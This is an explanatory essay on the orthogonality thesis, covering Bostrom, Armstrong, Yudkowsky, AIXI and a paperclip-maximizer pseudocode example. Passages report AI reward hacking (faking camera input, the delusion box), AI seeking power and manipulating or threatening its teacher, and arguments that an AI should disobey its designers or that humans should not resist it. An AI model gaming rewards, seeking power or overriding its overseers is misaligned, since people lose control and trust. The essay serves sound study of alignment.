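# Orthogonality of intelligence and goals: whether an unaligned superintelligence is possible in principle, even if moral realism is true

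## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, among possible minds and chiefly artificial ones, an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. On this view, a machine could predict and plan far better than any person and still pursue almost any goal, including ones that people find pointless or monstrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard wording in 2012, and it has since become a common premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity.

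The orthogonality thesis contradicts a view many people find natural, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out the right morality and act on it. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence* to challenge the instinct that "if the AI were so smart, it would figure out the right morality". He asked only that people who hold this view argue for it instead of treating it as the default. Some philosophers have argued for it, or at least for parts of it. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Alan Gewirth, in the twentieth century, held that any agent who reasons consistently must respect the freedom and well-being of every other agent.

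Most people who share the view probably did not get it from Gewirth. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett ran nine studies, with 3,895 participants, on what people infer about an agent's morals from its intelligence. In one study, 362 people in the UK read about either a man or a machine whose intelligence suddenly rose from very low to superhuman. The researchers told them to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. The participants still expected the smarter agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The effect was large for the machine (1.07 standard deviations) and about half as large for the man (0.56).

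### Intelligence, goals and paperclips

In this debate, "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and it implies nothing about which ends are good. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates this narrow sense of "intelligence" with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because his argument requires only that the man could still be an excellent planner. Anyone who thinks "intelligent" should mean more can substitute "efficient", as Armstrong suggests, without changing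 the argument.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* gives money as an example of an instrumental goal, since people want it for what it buys. Writers on AI often represent a final goal as an objective, or utility function, which is a rule *U* that gives each possible outcome a score. The agent tries to make this score high.

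The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, a machine for which *U* is the number of paperclips in an outcome. It therefore ranks a world with ten trillion paperclips and no people above a world with nine trillion paperclips and a flourishing humanity. The machine has no malice toward people, but they do not appear in *U*, so they matter to its plans only as helpers, obstacles or raw material. It is unaligned, meaning that its final goals conflict with human interests.

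Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants, makes the example of a paperclip maximizer harder to accept. If moral realism is correct, there are moral facts to discover, and it seems strange that a superintelligence would miss them. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* that an AI able to take over the world would surely know calculus, and that a mind that can discover mathematical facts could discover moral ones too. Bostrom maintains that the thesis could still hold, since an excellent planner might lack whatever further faculty moral insight requires.

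### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom formulates the orthogonality thesis as the claim that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", almost regardless of how intelligent it is. He pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, hence "orthogonal", and each point on the graph represents a logically possible agent. The picture is only approximate, because goals have no natural order along a line.

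The words "more or less" allow exceptions, and Bostrom names several. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold very complex motives. A goal must also connect to the processes that produce the agent's decisions, which takes computing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong says more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence*, the published version of his draft, that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals mathematically conflict with gains in intelligence. He imagines an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true sentence that a given consistent reasoner cannot prove, so this agent's target moves out of reach each time the agent improves. Other goals are too unwieldy to use.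 An agent cannot function intelligently if a description of its goal fills five planets, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks its goal.

Armstrong therefore sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals that are unfeasibly complex. For the rest, he defends a restricted thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals." The thesis covers only high intelligence because it is always possible to make an agent stupider. It concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals could exist, and leaves open whether a particular agent would keep its goal as its intelligence grew.

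These exceptions give little support to the view that a superintelligence will become moral, because the goal "make paperclips" is short and easy to check and does not mention the agent's intelligence.

### Weak and strong forms

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one by how much each claims about the quality of such an agent.

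Weak orthogonality is the claim that for any tractable goal, some possible highly intelligent agent pursues it. A goal is tractable if a capable planner could work out how to bring it about. Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not tractable, and neither is making a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero. (Armstrong is more generous here. He thinks that an intelligence can perfectly well have the goal of refuting a law of logic, although it will soon see what it is up against. Little hangs on the difference, since nobody worries about machines with impossible goals.)

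Strong orthogonality adds that such an agent need not be harder to design or less efficient, except where the goal itself makes it so. Yudkowsky illustrates this by supposing that aliens credibly offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People could work out how to make a great many paperclips without special trouble, and they would still take care of needs such as eating. According to strong orthogonality, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally intelligent agent that wants the payment.

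That claim could be false. Perhaps an agent could go on wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps the blind spot would make it a worse thinker in general. The paid agent would need no blind spot and would then outperform it. Yudkowsky would also count it against the thesis if the question "How do I make sure that I go on pursuing this?" proved especially hard for every goal except kindness. If he instead treated that difficulty as part of the goal's intractability, the strong form would be true by definition.

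In the comments on the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano tried to quantify the strong form of the thesis. Yudkowsky would call it true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had taken it to require efficiency that approaches 100% as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high even for a threshold of 50%, though at that threshold he would still have said "very likely". He wrote that if some goals do turn out to be unavailable to efficient agents, human values are much more likely to be among them than maximizing paperclips, so his doubt does not support moral optimism.

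The weak orthogonality thesis claims that for every tractable goal, there is some possible design for a highly intelligent agent that pursues it. The stronger claim that every such design could pursue any tractable goal is false. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, seeks a reward signal that reaches it through its senses. Yudkowsky points out that nobody could easily change that architecture to make it care about, for instance, the amount of diamond in the world. Likewise, an AI that engineers made by copying a human brain might well have human motives. These restrictive designs are compatible with the weak thesis as long as some other highly intelligent design can pursue the goals they exclude.

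The formula also doesn't specify how likely each goal is. It is compatible with a world in which one contrived design out of billions pursues paperclips and all the others are kind. "All goals are equally likely" is a claim about a probability distribution, which doesn't follow from claims about which designs exist.

To refute weak orthogonality, a critic has to name a tractable goal that no highly intelligent design could have. Armstrong describes two ways the thesis could similarly fail for machines that humans design. Under "incompleteness", humans could not build a superintelligence with goals from certain large categories. Under "convergence", every superintelligence that humans could build would end up with one of a small set of goals. People who expect every superintelligence to become moral are committed to something like convergence, which is a much stronger claim than they need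 to contradict the thesis.

### From possible to likely

"Could exist" hides several different claims, and much of the quarrel over the thesis comes from moving between them without notice.

| Grade | What it means for the paperclip maximizer | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical possibility | The description contains no contradiction | A proof that high intelligence excludes this goal |
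| Physical possibility | Some arrangement of matter, within real limits on computing, would be one | A law or resource limit that blocks every such arrangement |
| Buildability | People could produce one with methods within their reach | A barrier common to all those methods |
| Likelihood | People will probably produce one, or something like it | Evidence about what developers aim for and how often they miss |

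Each row's claim implies the claims above it but none of those below. Even the claim in the top row needs an argument. Bentham's Bulldog objects that people defend the thesis by saying they can imagine an arbitrarily smart paperclip maximizer. The objection is fair, because a person can also imagine a mathematician announcing the largest prime number, though none exists. AIXI shows the difference between the first two rows, since its definition is consistent but no physical computer could run it.

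Bostrom claims only that the combination of high intelligence with almost any goal is logically possible. In a footnote he denies that the thesis makes it easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. Armstrong extends the thesis to machines that humans could build, but admits that he cannot prove it for them. This stronger claim depends on facts about engineering. If copying human brains were the only workable route to superintelligence, a paperclip maximizer might be physically possible even though no one could build it. Yudkowsky therefore uses a separate name, "implementation dependence", for the claim that the methods open to humans are varied enough to produce both aligned and unaligned machines. He bases his case for working on alignment on that claim.

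How likely an AI is to have a particular goal is a separate question. In the 2012 draft, Armstrong predicted that by the time the first AIs were about to be built, the thesis would "have pretty much collapsed" as a guide to what to expect. People could still say that an AI with any goal was possible in theory, but they would know enough about the methods and designers to expect particular goals or particular errors. It is a pity that he left this passage out of the published paper, because it distinguishes possibility from likelihood more clearly than anything he kept.

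Yudkowsky offered the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) a list of premises, beginning with orthogonality, which he glossed as AIs being "not automatically nice". Caplan accepted the gloss but called it a flimsy reason to worry, since humans are not automatically nice either. He said that a conclusion about danger would require the premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Discussing another premise on the list, Yudkowsky replied in the comments that only probabilities matter.

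Critics charge that advocates of the thesis use one name for two or three different claims. They say that advocates, when challenged, defend the claim that an unaligned superintelligence is possible, but afterwards argue as though this implied a substantial danger. Some advocates are even said to argue as though a superintelligence would draw its goals at random from all possible goals, which would make a human-friendly one very unlikely, but engineers do not choose goals at random. The name of the thesis encourages this confusion, because "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated" to anyone who knows a little statistics. Some of the wording used to state the thesis does too. When Armstrong writes that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, he means that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, but a reader can easily take him to mean that intelligence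 is no evidence about goals.

Even careful writers sometimes confuse what the thesis says is possible with what is likely. Myers and Everett correctly state that the thesis is compatible with a positive correlation between intelligence and moral alignment. But they later infer from the thesis that an AI's intelligence should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals, which would be false if the correlation existed. Critics make the reverse mistake when they treat evidence about what is likely as evidence against the thesis. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), an evaluation of AI decisions in science-fiction scenarios, presents the common sense of current models as a challenge to the thesis. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic" because evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden. Both observations may bear on what people are likely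 to build, but neither rules out a possible design that combines high intelligence with the goal of making paperclips.

The charge is sound against anyone who infers a high probability of disaster from the thesis alone. As Dung observes, a superintelligence could be very likely to have moral goals even if the thesis is true, and that likelihood would undermine the case for existential risk. But the charge does not count against the thesis itself, and defenders often use the thesis to support weaker conclusions than their critics suppose. Armstrong says its relevance to designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence will not guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Orthogonality*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use the thesis to answer the intuition that a smart machine would drop a boring goal for a better one. They say explicitly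 that it has no bearing on how easy any goal is to instil, and they argue separately that present training methods favour strange and unintended goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) combines the thesis with a premise about which means serve most goals, and concludes only that developers should not be *extremely* confident before deployment that an AI will not seek power.

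So the thesis removes one reason for complacency and one for despair. If almost any goal can accompany high intelligence, then kindness can too, and Yudkowsky lists the possibility of building a "nice" AI among the thesis's consequences. Claims about probability need their own support. Bostrom makes one when he says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He may be right, but his claim does not follow from the thesis.

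### Two meanings of "unaligned"

An unaligned machine, in the sense given above, has final goals that conflict with human interests. People also call a machine unaligned if its goals conflict with what is right. If moral realism is true, a machine can be unaligned in one sense and not the other, because what is right may not always be good for humans.

Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that if there are objective moral values and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with those values "regardless of whether this is what human designers want". In her view, the AI will have a duty to disobey where the designers' list of values departs from the objective one, for example by treating the AI as a mere tool. She also holds that a free agent can recognise a duty and break it, which is in tension with her claim that the AI will align. Dung notes in a footnote that a morally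 adequate superintelligence might cause humanity's extinction if that were morally good, and that people probably ought not to resist it in that case.

Suppose, for example, that animals matter morally far more than most people think. A superintelligence that did what was right might close every slaughterhouse over its owners' objections, and they would call it unaligned. One that served its owners faithfully would keep the slaughterhouses open and do wrong on an enormous scale. Proving that every superintelligence must act rightly would therefore refute the orthogonality thesis, but showing that humans were safe would take a further premise about how much weight morality gives to human interests. The paperclip maximizer example obscures this difference between acting rightly and being safe for humans, because on almost any moral view the maximizer is both bad for people and wrong.

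## Building an agent from search, objective and output

The most direct way to show that a superintelligence with a strange goal could exist is to describe one. The usual description is of a machine whose predicting and planning parts are separate from the part that holds the goal, so a designer could replace the goal without changing anything else. Bostrom relies on this separation when he writes that intelligent search for good plans "can be performed in the service of any goal". He gives it only one sentence, which is too little, because most objections to the orthogonality thesis are objections to one part of this machine or to how its parts connect.

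### The parts of the machine

A world model predicts the outcomes of each action the machine could take. The objective *U* scores each predicted outcome. The search looks for a plan whose predicted outcomes score high, and the output component carries out that plan, for instance by driving motors or sending messages.

A self-driving car has this structure on a small scale. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) describes how Google's car matched the roads, signals and pedestrians around it to a stored map. An algorithm then used the map to choose the quickest route to the destination the passengers chose. If they change their minds, the car can use the same map to find a new route.

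In symbols, the search picks the policy π*, where

```
π* = argmax[π]  Σ[outcomes]  P(outcome | π) × U(outcome)
```

A policy π is a rule for what to do in each situation that might come up, and a plan with no branches is the simplest kind. *P*(outcome | π) is the world model's probability for an outcome if the machine follows π. The sum over all outcomes is the policy's expected score, and "argmax" means the policy for which that sum is largest. As a program, the whole machine is short:

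```
function choose(policies, world_model, U):
    best = none
    best_score = -infinity
    for each policy in policies:
        score = 0
        for each (outcome, probability) in world_model(policy):
            score = score + probability * U(outcome)
        if score > best_score:
            best = policy
            best_score = score
    return best

carry_out(choose(policies, world_model, U))
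```

*U* does its work in one line, the one that adds to the score. The forecast on the line above comes from the world model alone, so replacing *U* cannot make the forecast any worse. (No physical machine could try every policy. It would have to search selectively, and that might tie the parts together in ways this listing leaves out.)

### Three plans for a paperclip machine

Suppose the machine has three plans to choose from. Plan A makes 100 paperclips and harms nobody. Plan B strips a town for its metal and kills 50 people. It has a 90% chance of making 1,000 paperclips and a 10% chance of making none. Plan C builds a hospital, which makes no paperclips and saves 200 lives.

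| Plan | *U* = paperclips | *U* = net lives saved | *U* = paperclips, minus 10,000 for wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: make 100 clips harmlessly | 100 | 0 | **100** |
| B: strip the town | **900** | −50 | −9,000 |
| C: build the hospital | 0 | **200** | 0 |

If *U* counts paperclips, the machine chooses B, which has an expected score of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. If *U* counts net lives saved, it chooses C. In both cases it makes the same forecasts of how many clips the town would yield and how many of its people would die, so it predicts equally well with either objective.

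Now suppose that moral realism is true, that B is wrong, and that the world model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "B is wrong" and represents A and C as permissible. If *U* counts only paperclips, B still scores 900, because no step of the calculation uses that probability. The machine chooses differently only if *U* depends on the moral belief. The *U* in the last column of the table subtracts 10,000 points for wrongdoing, so B loses 0.99 × 10,000 = 9,900 points in expectation and A wins. With a penalty of only 500, B would still win with a score of 405, and the penalty has to exceed about 808 before A overtakes it.

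A moral belief could also change the choice indirectly, by changing the forecasts. People who see that B is wrong may fight back, and a good world model would predict this. If their resistance cut B's chance of success below 10%, A would win even with *U* = paperclips. But the machine would be avoiding the resistance, not the wrong, so it would choose B again if B could be carried out while the town slept. Hibbard imagines a corporation whose chief executive tells a very capable AI to maximize profits. The AI avoids harmful acts when their legal consequences would reduce profits, and commits them when it can calculate a way around the consequences. Hibbard concludes that if an AI is to respect social norms, its designers must include them in its instructions.

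They could do so, since *U* can represent far more than counts of things. Hibbard notes that any preferences that are complete (they rank every pair of outcomes) and transitive (if X beats Y and Y beats Z, then X beats Z) can be expressed as a utility function. Even a morality of strict rules can often be expressed this way. Armstrong suggests scoring a flawless record of right decisions as 1 and anything less as 0. Circular preferences cannot be expressed this way, because no set of scores can put X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. A commenter on the Arbital entry offered them as a case where loose arguments for orthogonality prove too much. That objection works against the argument that the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain nearly everything, but not against the machine described here, whose design already excludes circular preferences.

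### Why the paperclip question is purely factual

Yudkowsky builds much of his case on the point that "How many paperclips would this policy yield?" and "Which policy would yield a lot of them?" are purely factual questions. He takes this point from David Hume, who complained that writers on morality slide from "is" statements to "ought" statements without explaining the step. Hume held that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. Yudkowsky needs only the much weaker claim that a reasoner can settle some questions, including the paperclip ones, without first settling what is better or worse.

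A moral realist can accept this. Even if "B is wrong" is as much a fact as any in chemistry, a metallurgist can work out how much usable steel a town contains without knowing it. A superintelligence might come to know that fact anyway, as the realist may argue, but adding it to the world model would not change the estimate of the steel.

Yudkowsky prefers to picture such a machine as a system that answers only factual questions. He thinks it is misleading to picture it as having values of its own, a rival morality with paperclips at the top. That picture invites the question of why such an intelligent being fails to notice that human values are better justified than its own. When the machine takes a person apart for raw material, it has correctly computed that this action leads to more paperclips, without judging that human life is worthless. Its behaviour therefore gives no evidence about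 what is valuable, and building it would not make moral realism any less plausible.

One might object that a good reasoner has to decide which questions deserve effort, which seems to require value judgments. In his Arbital entry, Yudkowsky concedes that an efficient agent needs some way to rank questions, but argues that it can derive the ranking from its goal. A paperclip maximizer, for example, can estimate how many more paperclips a given piece of research would lead to. If a critic can see that studying electromagnetism would help it make more paperclips, a planner at least as good as the critic would see this too, even without curiosity. This reply is convincing for research with a foreseeable use, but less convincing for research whose use nobody can foresee, where human scientists rely on curiosity. Even so, a designer could give the machine a habit of broad exploration without giving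 it any concern for people.

### AIXI

The pseudocode takes a good world model for granted. Hutter showed, at least mathematically, where one could come from. His agent AIXI starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and interacts with them in cycles numbered 1 to *m*. In cycle *k* it takes an action `a_k`, such as moving a limb, and then receives an observation `o_k`, such as a camera image, together with a reward `r_k`, which is simply a number. For an agent that plays chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the simplest version of AIXI in one line:

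```
a_k = argmax[a_k] Σ[o_k r_k] … max[a_m] Σ[o_m r_m]  (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

where q ranges over the programs for which  T(q, a_1 … a_m) = o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m
```

The terms are easiest to follow from right to left.

- `q` is a computer program that might be generating everything the agent experiences, and `T` is a universal computer, which can run any program. (Hutter writes *U* for this computer, a letter already in use here for the objective.)
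- The condition on the second line keeps only the programs that reproduce the agent's observations and rewards exactly when they receive its actions as input. AIXI learns by elimination, since each new observation rules out the programs that predicted something else.
- `2^(−ℓ(q))` is the weight of a program that is ℓ(q) bits long. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more.
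- `r_k + … + r_m` is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. This is the objective.
- The alternating `max` and `Σ` are the search. AIXI averages over what the environment might do next, takes the best action in each case, averages again, and continues to the last cycle. A chess program looks ahead in a similar way, except that it assumes the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average.

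Suppose elimination has left only two programs, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so AIXI treats the shorter one as four times as probable (80% to 20%). The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and the longer one predicts the opposite. Turning left therefore has an expected reward of 0.8, and AIXI turns left. If no reward arrives, AIXI eliminates the shorter program and turns right the next time.

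Hutter claims that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is weaker than it may sound, because a specialist that knew chess from the start would beat AIXI at chess, and the claim requires only that the specialist do worse somewhere else. Hutter admits that some of the optimality results are weaker than one would like, but thinks AIXI is probably optimal in stronger senses too. An earlier presentation of the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, refers to "strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

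*From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates the result that no agent has a higher expected total reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with the simpler ones weighted more heavily. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this weighted average as a definition of intelligence, so calling AIXI the most intelligent agent depends on accepting their definition. It also depends on the choice of the computer `T`, which determines which programs count as short. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) examines this choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI stands outside the environment it acts on, which no physical machine can do.

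The formula matters for the orthogonality thesis because it treats rewards only as numbers that come from outside. It averages over environments that reward making paperclips and environments that reward feeding the hungry, and AIXI uses the same procedure in all of them. A scaled-down approximation called MC-AIXI-CTW is a modest practical illustration. The same program learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

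### Rewards and the world outside

Armstrong at first thought AIXI settled the theoretical question. He wrote in the 2012 draft of his paper that AIXI and its computable relatives "work for whatever utility function is plugged into them", so the thesis seemed "trivially true" in the extreme theoretical case. Yudkowsky's comment on the draft began "False". AIXI cannot maximize the number of paperclips in the world because it seeks only its reward signal, and its formula contains no term for paperclips or for the world.

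Armstrong thanked him and changed the text. In the published version, Armstrong pairs any measurable goal with a reward signal, which the agent receives when it brings about the states the goal describes, and says that AIXI works for any such signal. A footnote sets aside the problem of what it takes to measure a goal, which is where the difficulty lies. Suppose a camera counts the machine's paperclips and sends the count to AIXI as its reward. The machine then has a fourth plan, which is to put a photograph of a million paperclips in front of the camera. This plan scores 0 with *U* = paperclips, but it would earn AIXI a reward of a million, more than stripping the town would.

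Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave this problem a general form in 2011, which Hibbard (2012) sets out in *Model-based Utility Functions*. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Let *p* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let the maximum reward be 1. If the agent goes for the box, it can expect at least *p*. If it leaves the box alone and works for an average reward of *r*, it can expect at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). With *r* = 0.8, going for the box has the higher expected reward once *p* passes 5/6, and an agent that explores its surroundings can become almost certain that the box is there. Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs, but they apply to many kinds of agent besides AIXI.

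Hutter was less sure about this behaviour. He guessed that a robot with AIXI for a brain would probably not hack its own reward system, or "take drugs", because doing so would soon kill it and it would lose its future rewards. But he also listed manipulating or threatening its teacher as ways to get more reward, and left open whether pure reward maximizers would be friendly or psychopathic.

The correction does not affect the claim that an unaligned superintelligence is possible. A machine that wants only a high number on its reward channel has no more concern for people than a paperclip maximizer has, and it has reason to seize control of the channel and guard it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give it. The correction does weaken the claim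 that a superintelligence's goal could be almost anything. If every superintelligence had to resemble AIXI, they would all want reward, and the orthogonality thesis would be false, but that would be no reassurance. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano took seriously the possibility that efficient agents are better at pursuing goals about their own sense data than goals about the outside world.

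Daniel Dewey, an AI researcher, proposed in 2011 to replace the agent's reward with a score for its entire history of actions and observations. Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* is a similar proposal. Because the history includes actions, a designer can write a rule that gives no credit for paperclips the agent "sees" after gluing a photograph of them to its camera. But the rule applies to sense data and actions, never directly to paperclips, so the designer has to anticipate this trick and every other. Dewey also described agents that start out unsure which utility function is right and treat their experience as evidence about it. Such an agent may shift the evidence toward utility functions that are easier to satisfy, a problem that *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates from the direct kind of self-delusion.

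In Hibbard's repair, the agent first learns a model of its environment and then computes its score from the state of the model instead of from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness is one of his motives. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He judges how they are doing from his mental model instead of from what he sees at the moment, so a film of happy dogs would not satisfy him.

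Hibbard's worked example is a toy world with three on-off variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step. The agent can see two of the three. It earns a point whenever its action matches the variable it cannot see, and it has a switch that lets it overwrite its observations. He proves that the agent leaves the switch alone once it has learned the right model. Using the switch would earn nothing, since the score does not depend on what the agent sees. The agent would also lose points, because it would miss the occasional errors in the pattern and guess the hidden variable less accurately. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* similarly concludes that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if it maximizes a utility function that depends only on the true inner state of the world.

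AIXI's candidate programs can represent the world in any way, including as atoms, fields or patterns in the pixels, so the best program may not contain an item labelled "paperclip". Hibbard's repair therefore requires the designer to supply a specification, such as a description or a set of images. The agent matches this to some structure in the model it has learned, but the match can fail. Hibbard accepts that his method won't work for arbitrary environments, and that he shows it working by example without proving that it works for a broad class of agents. He thinks it should work for agents that humans design for the physical world, which they already know a good deal about.

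Wyeth and Hutter generalize AIXI so that it can maximize any *continuous* utility function of its history, and they prove that a best policy then exists. Continuity means, roughly, that once a history is long enough, the rest of it can make only a small difference to the score. To show why they need this condition, they describe an agent that can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it presses at step *t*. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but the agent must press eventually to get it, so no policy is best. An unlimited count of all the paperclips ever made isn't continuous either, although a count that gives less and less weight to later paperclips can be. Wyeth and Hutter say that a user-specifiable utility function may be desirable for alignment, but it would also let a user give the agent the goal of making paperclips.

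The theory allows a very wide choice of goals about an agent's history, but it does not yet include a general method for giving an agent goals about things in a world it has to discover from nothing. This gap matters less to the orthogonality thesis than to engineers, because the thesis requires only one possible agent for each goal, and that agent may have built-in knowledge. Hibbard observes that when designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program the model in advance and write the utility function in its terms. Armstrong's alternative to AIXI uses this approach. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that knows the laws of physics, computes the future and advises an obedient agent inside. Since the model already includes physics, defining "paperclip" by its physical structure is tedious but raises no problem in principle.

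### The build argument

The argument that this machine makes possible, the build argument, has four premises:

1. The search works for any tractable objective.
2. The objective stays as the designers set it.
3. Nothing that the world model learns replaces the objective.
4. Nothing outside the machine stops it.

If all four premises are true of some possible machine, and its search and world model are good enough, then setting *U* to the number of paperclips gives a superintelligence that pursues paperclips and keeps pursuing them. Most objections to orthogonality are objections to just one of these premises.

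| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| 1. The search works for any tractable objective | With limited computing power, intelligence and goals become so entangled that only some goals allow high intelligence |
| 2. The objective stays as set | An agent able to reflect on a pointless goal, or to rewrite its own program, would give the goal up |
| 3. Nothing learned replaces the objective | A superintelligence would discover what is right, and this knowledge would move it to act |
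| 4. Nothing outside stops the machine | The universe, or some power in it, would prevent such a machine from succeeding |

The weak form of the thesis needs only the first premise. An agent that planned brilliantly to make paperclips for one afternoon, and then abandoned that goal, would satisfy it. But people who hope that intelligence will bring morality could accept this without giving up much, because their hope is about the goals such agents eventually have. The remaining premises deal with those.

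The objection to premise 3 must show both that a superintelligence would learn the moral truth and that this knowledge would change its objective or override it. Showing the first is not enough. In the example of the three plans, the world model assigned a 99% probability to stripping the town being wrong, and the machine still chose to strip it. Some philosophers hold that moral judgments motivate by their nature. One of Bostrom's replies is that a system could be highly intelligent and yet so alien that it contains nothing that works like a human belief or desire. The pseudocode fits that description. It has forecasts and scores, and a theory about what beliefs do to the person who holds them may not apply to it.

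Another objection is that the build argument assumes its conclusion. Armstrong comes close to agreeing. In the published paper, he says the thesis is trivially true of an AI whose utility function is part of its program, because the designers can substitute another function. He contrasts this with a utility function that only describes an agent whose preferences arise in some other way, as human preferences do. Many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function to replace.

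The complaint is partly right. The pseudocode shows that the quality of such a machine's forecasts does not depend on *U*, but not that such a machine can be superintelligent. AIXI and its generalizations show that it can, but only with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky thinks they still matter, because they are counterexamples to any claim about what *all* possible minds must want, and because he knows of no reason why real computers could run maximizers of worthwhile happiness but not paperclip maximizers. Christiano is more cautious. He wrote that the only robust argument for the thesis is that unbounded agents are probably orthogonal, that even this is "a bit dicey", and that it has no bearing on efficiency.

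Armstrong's draft contains a version of the build argument that doesn't assume the superintelligence has a utility function. Suppose someone builds an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a given action. Connect it to an AI of human-level ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The lesser AI goes through possible actions, asks the oracle how each would turn out, and picks the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they make up a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. To deny that this is possible, a critic has to say that nobody could build an oracle, or that an oracle would stop giving accurate answers when the wrong party asked. An oracle with goals of its own might indeed refuse or lie, but it would then be more than a device for answering questions, and the critic would have to explain why accurate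 prediction requires such goals.

As a possible explanation, one commenter on the draft suggested that improving oneself beyond a certain point may take "philosophical ability", a knack for solving confused problems that resist formal statement, and that this ability may reliably lead its owner to one particular goal. If so, the planning and the goal would have a common source, and designers could not vary one without the other. Armstrong answered that nobody knows enough about philosophical ability to rule this out or to call it likely, and that he was arguing only that it is very unlikely. The commenter found "very unlikely" too strong, suggesting that philosophical reasoning tends to avoid whatever is arbitrary, so the ultimate philosopher might dismiss every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Another participant asked how avoiding arbitrary goals would help an agent achieve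 the goal it already has. It would not help the paperclip machine, since switching to pleasure would mean fewer paperclips. The hypothesis therefore also requires that no design can have the planning ability without the distaste for arbitrary goals.

One objection to the build argument is that if designers can give a superintelligence any goal, perhaps they can also give it any belief, such as that 2 + 2 = 5, which surely no superintelligence believes. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky finds that this objection works against some arguments for orthogonality, such as the appeal to the number of possible minds. But nobody has produced an otherwise effective design that lets its builder choose what 2 + 2 equals. The example of the three plans shows why. Exchanging paperclips for lives changes the final ranking but none of the forecasts, whereas false arithmetic would corrupt the forecasts, the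 expected scores and the ranking. A moral realist might reply that a false morality is the same kind of error as false arithmetic, but the paperclip machine holds no false moral belief and was correctly almost certain that plan B was wrong.

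## Whether the parts stay separate in a machine of realistic size

The choosing program described above would search equally well if its objective were changed, because it tried every policy. A physical machine can consider only a few plans, and the right way to pick them may depend on its objective. If so, changing the objective could ruin the search. The build argument's first premise, that the search works for any tractable objective, would then be true of AIXI but false of every machine that could exist.

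### The best paperclip program that fits in a computer

Armstrong moves from ideal agents to physical ones with a thought experiment, in which an agent with unlimited resources and some goal G designs a machine that could run in the real world and would serve G as well as possible. Armstrong argues that this machine would be what the orthogonality thesis requires, a highly intelligent and physically possible agent with goal G. The designer need not exist for the argument to work, because any design it could find is a possible design.

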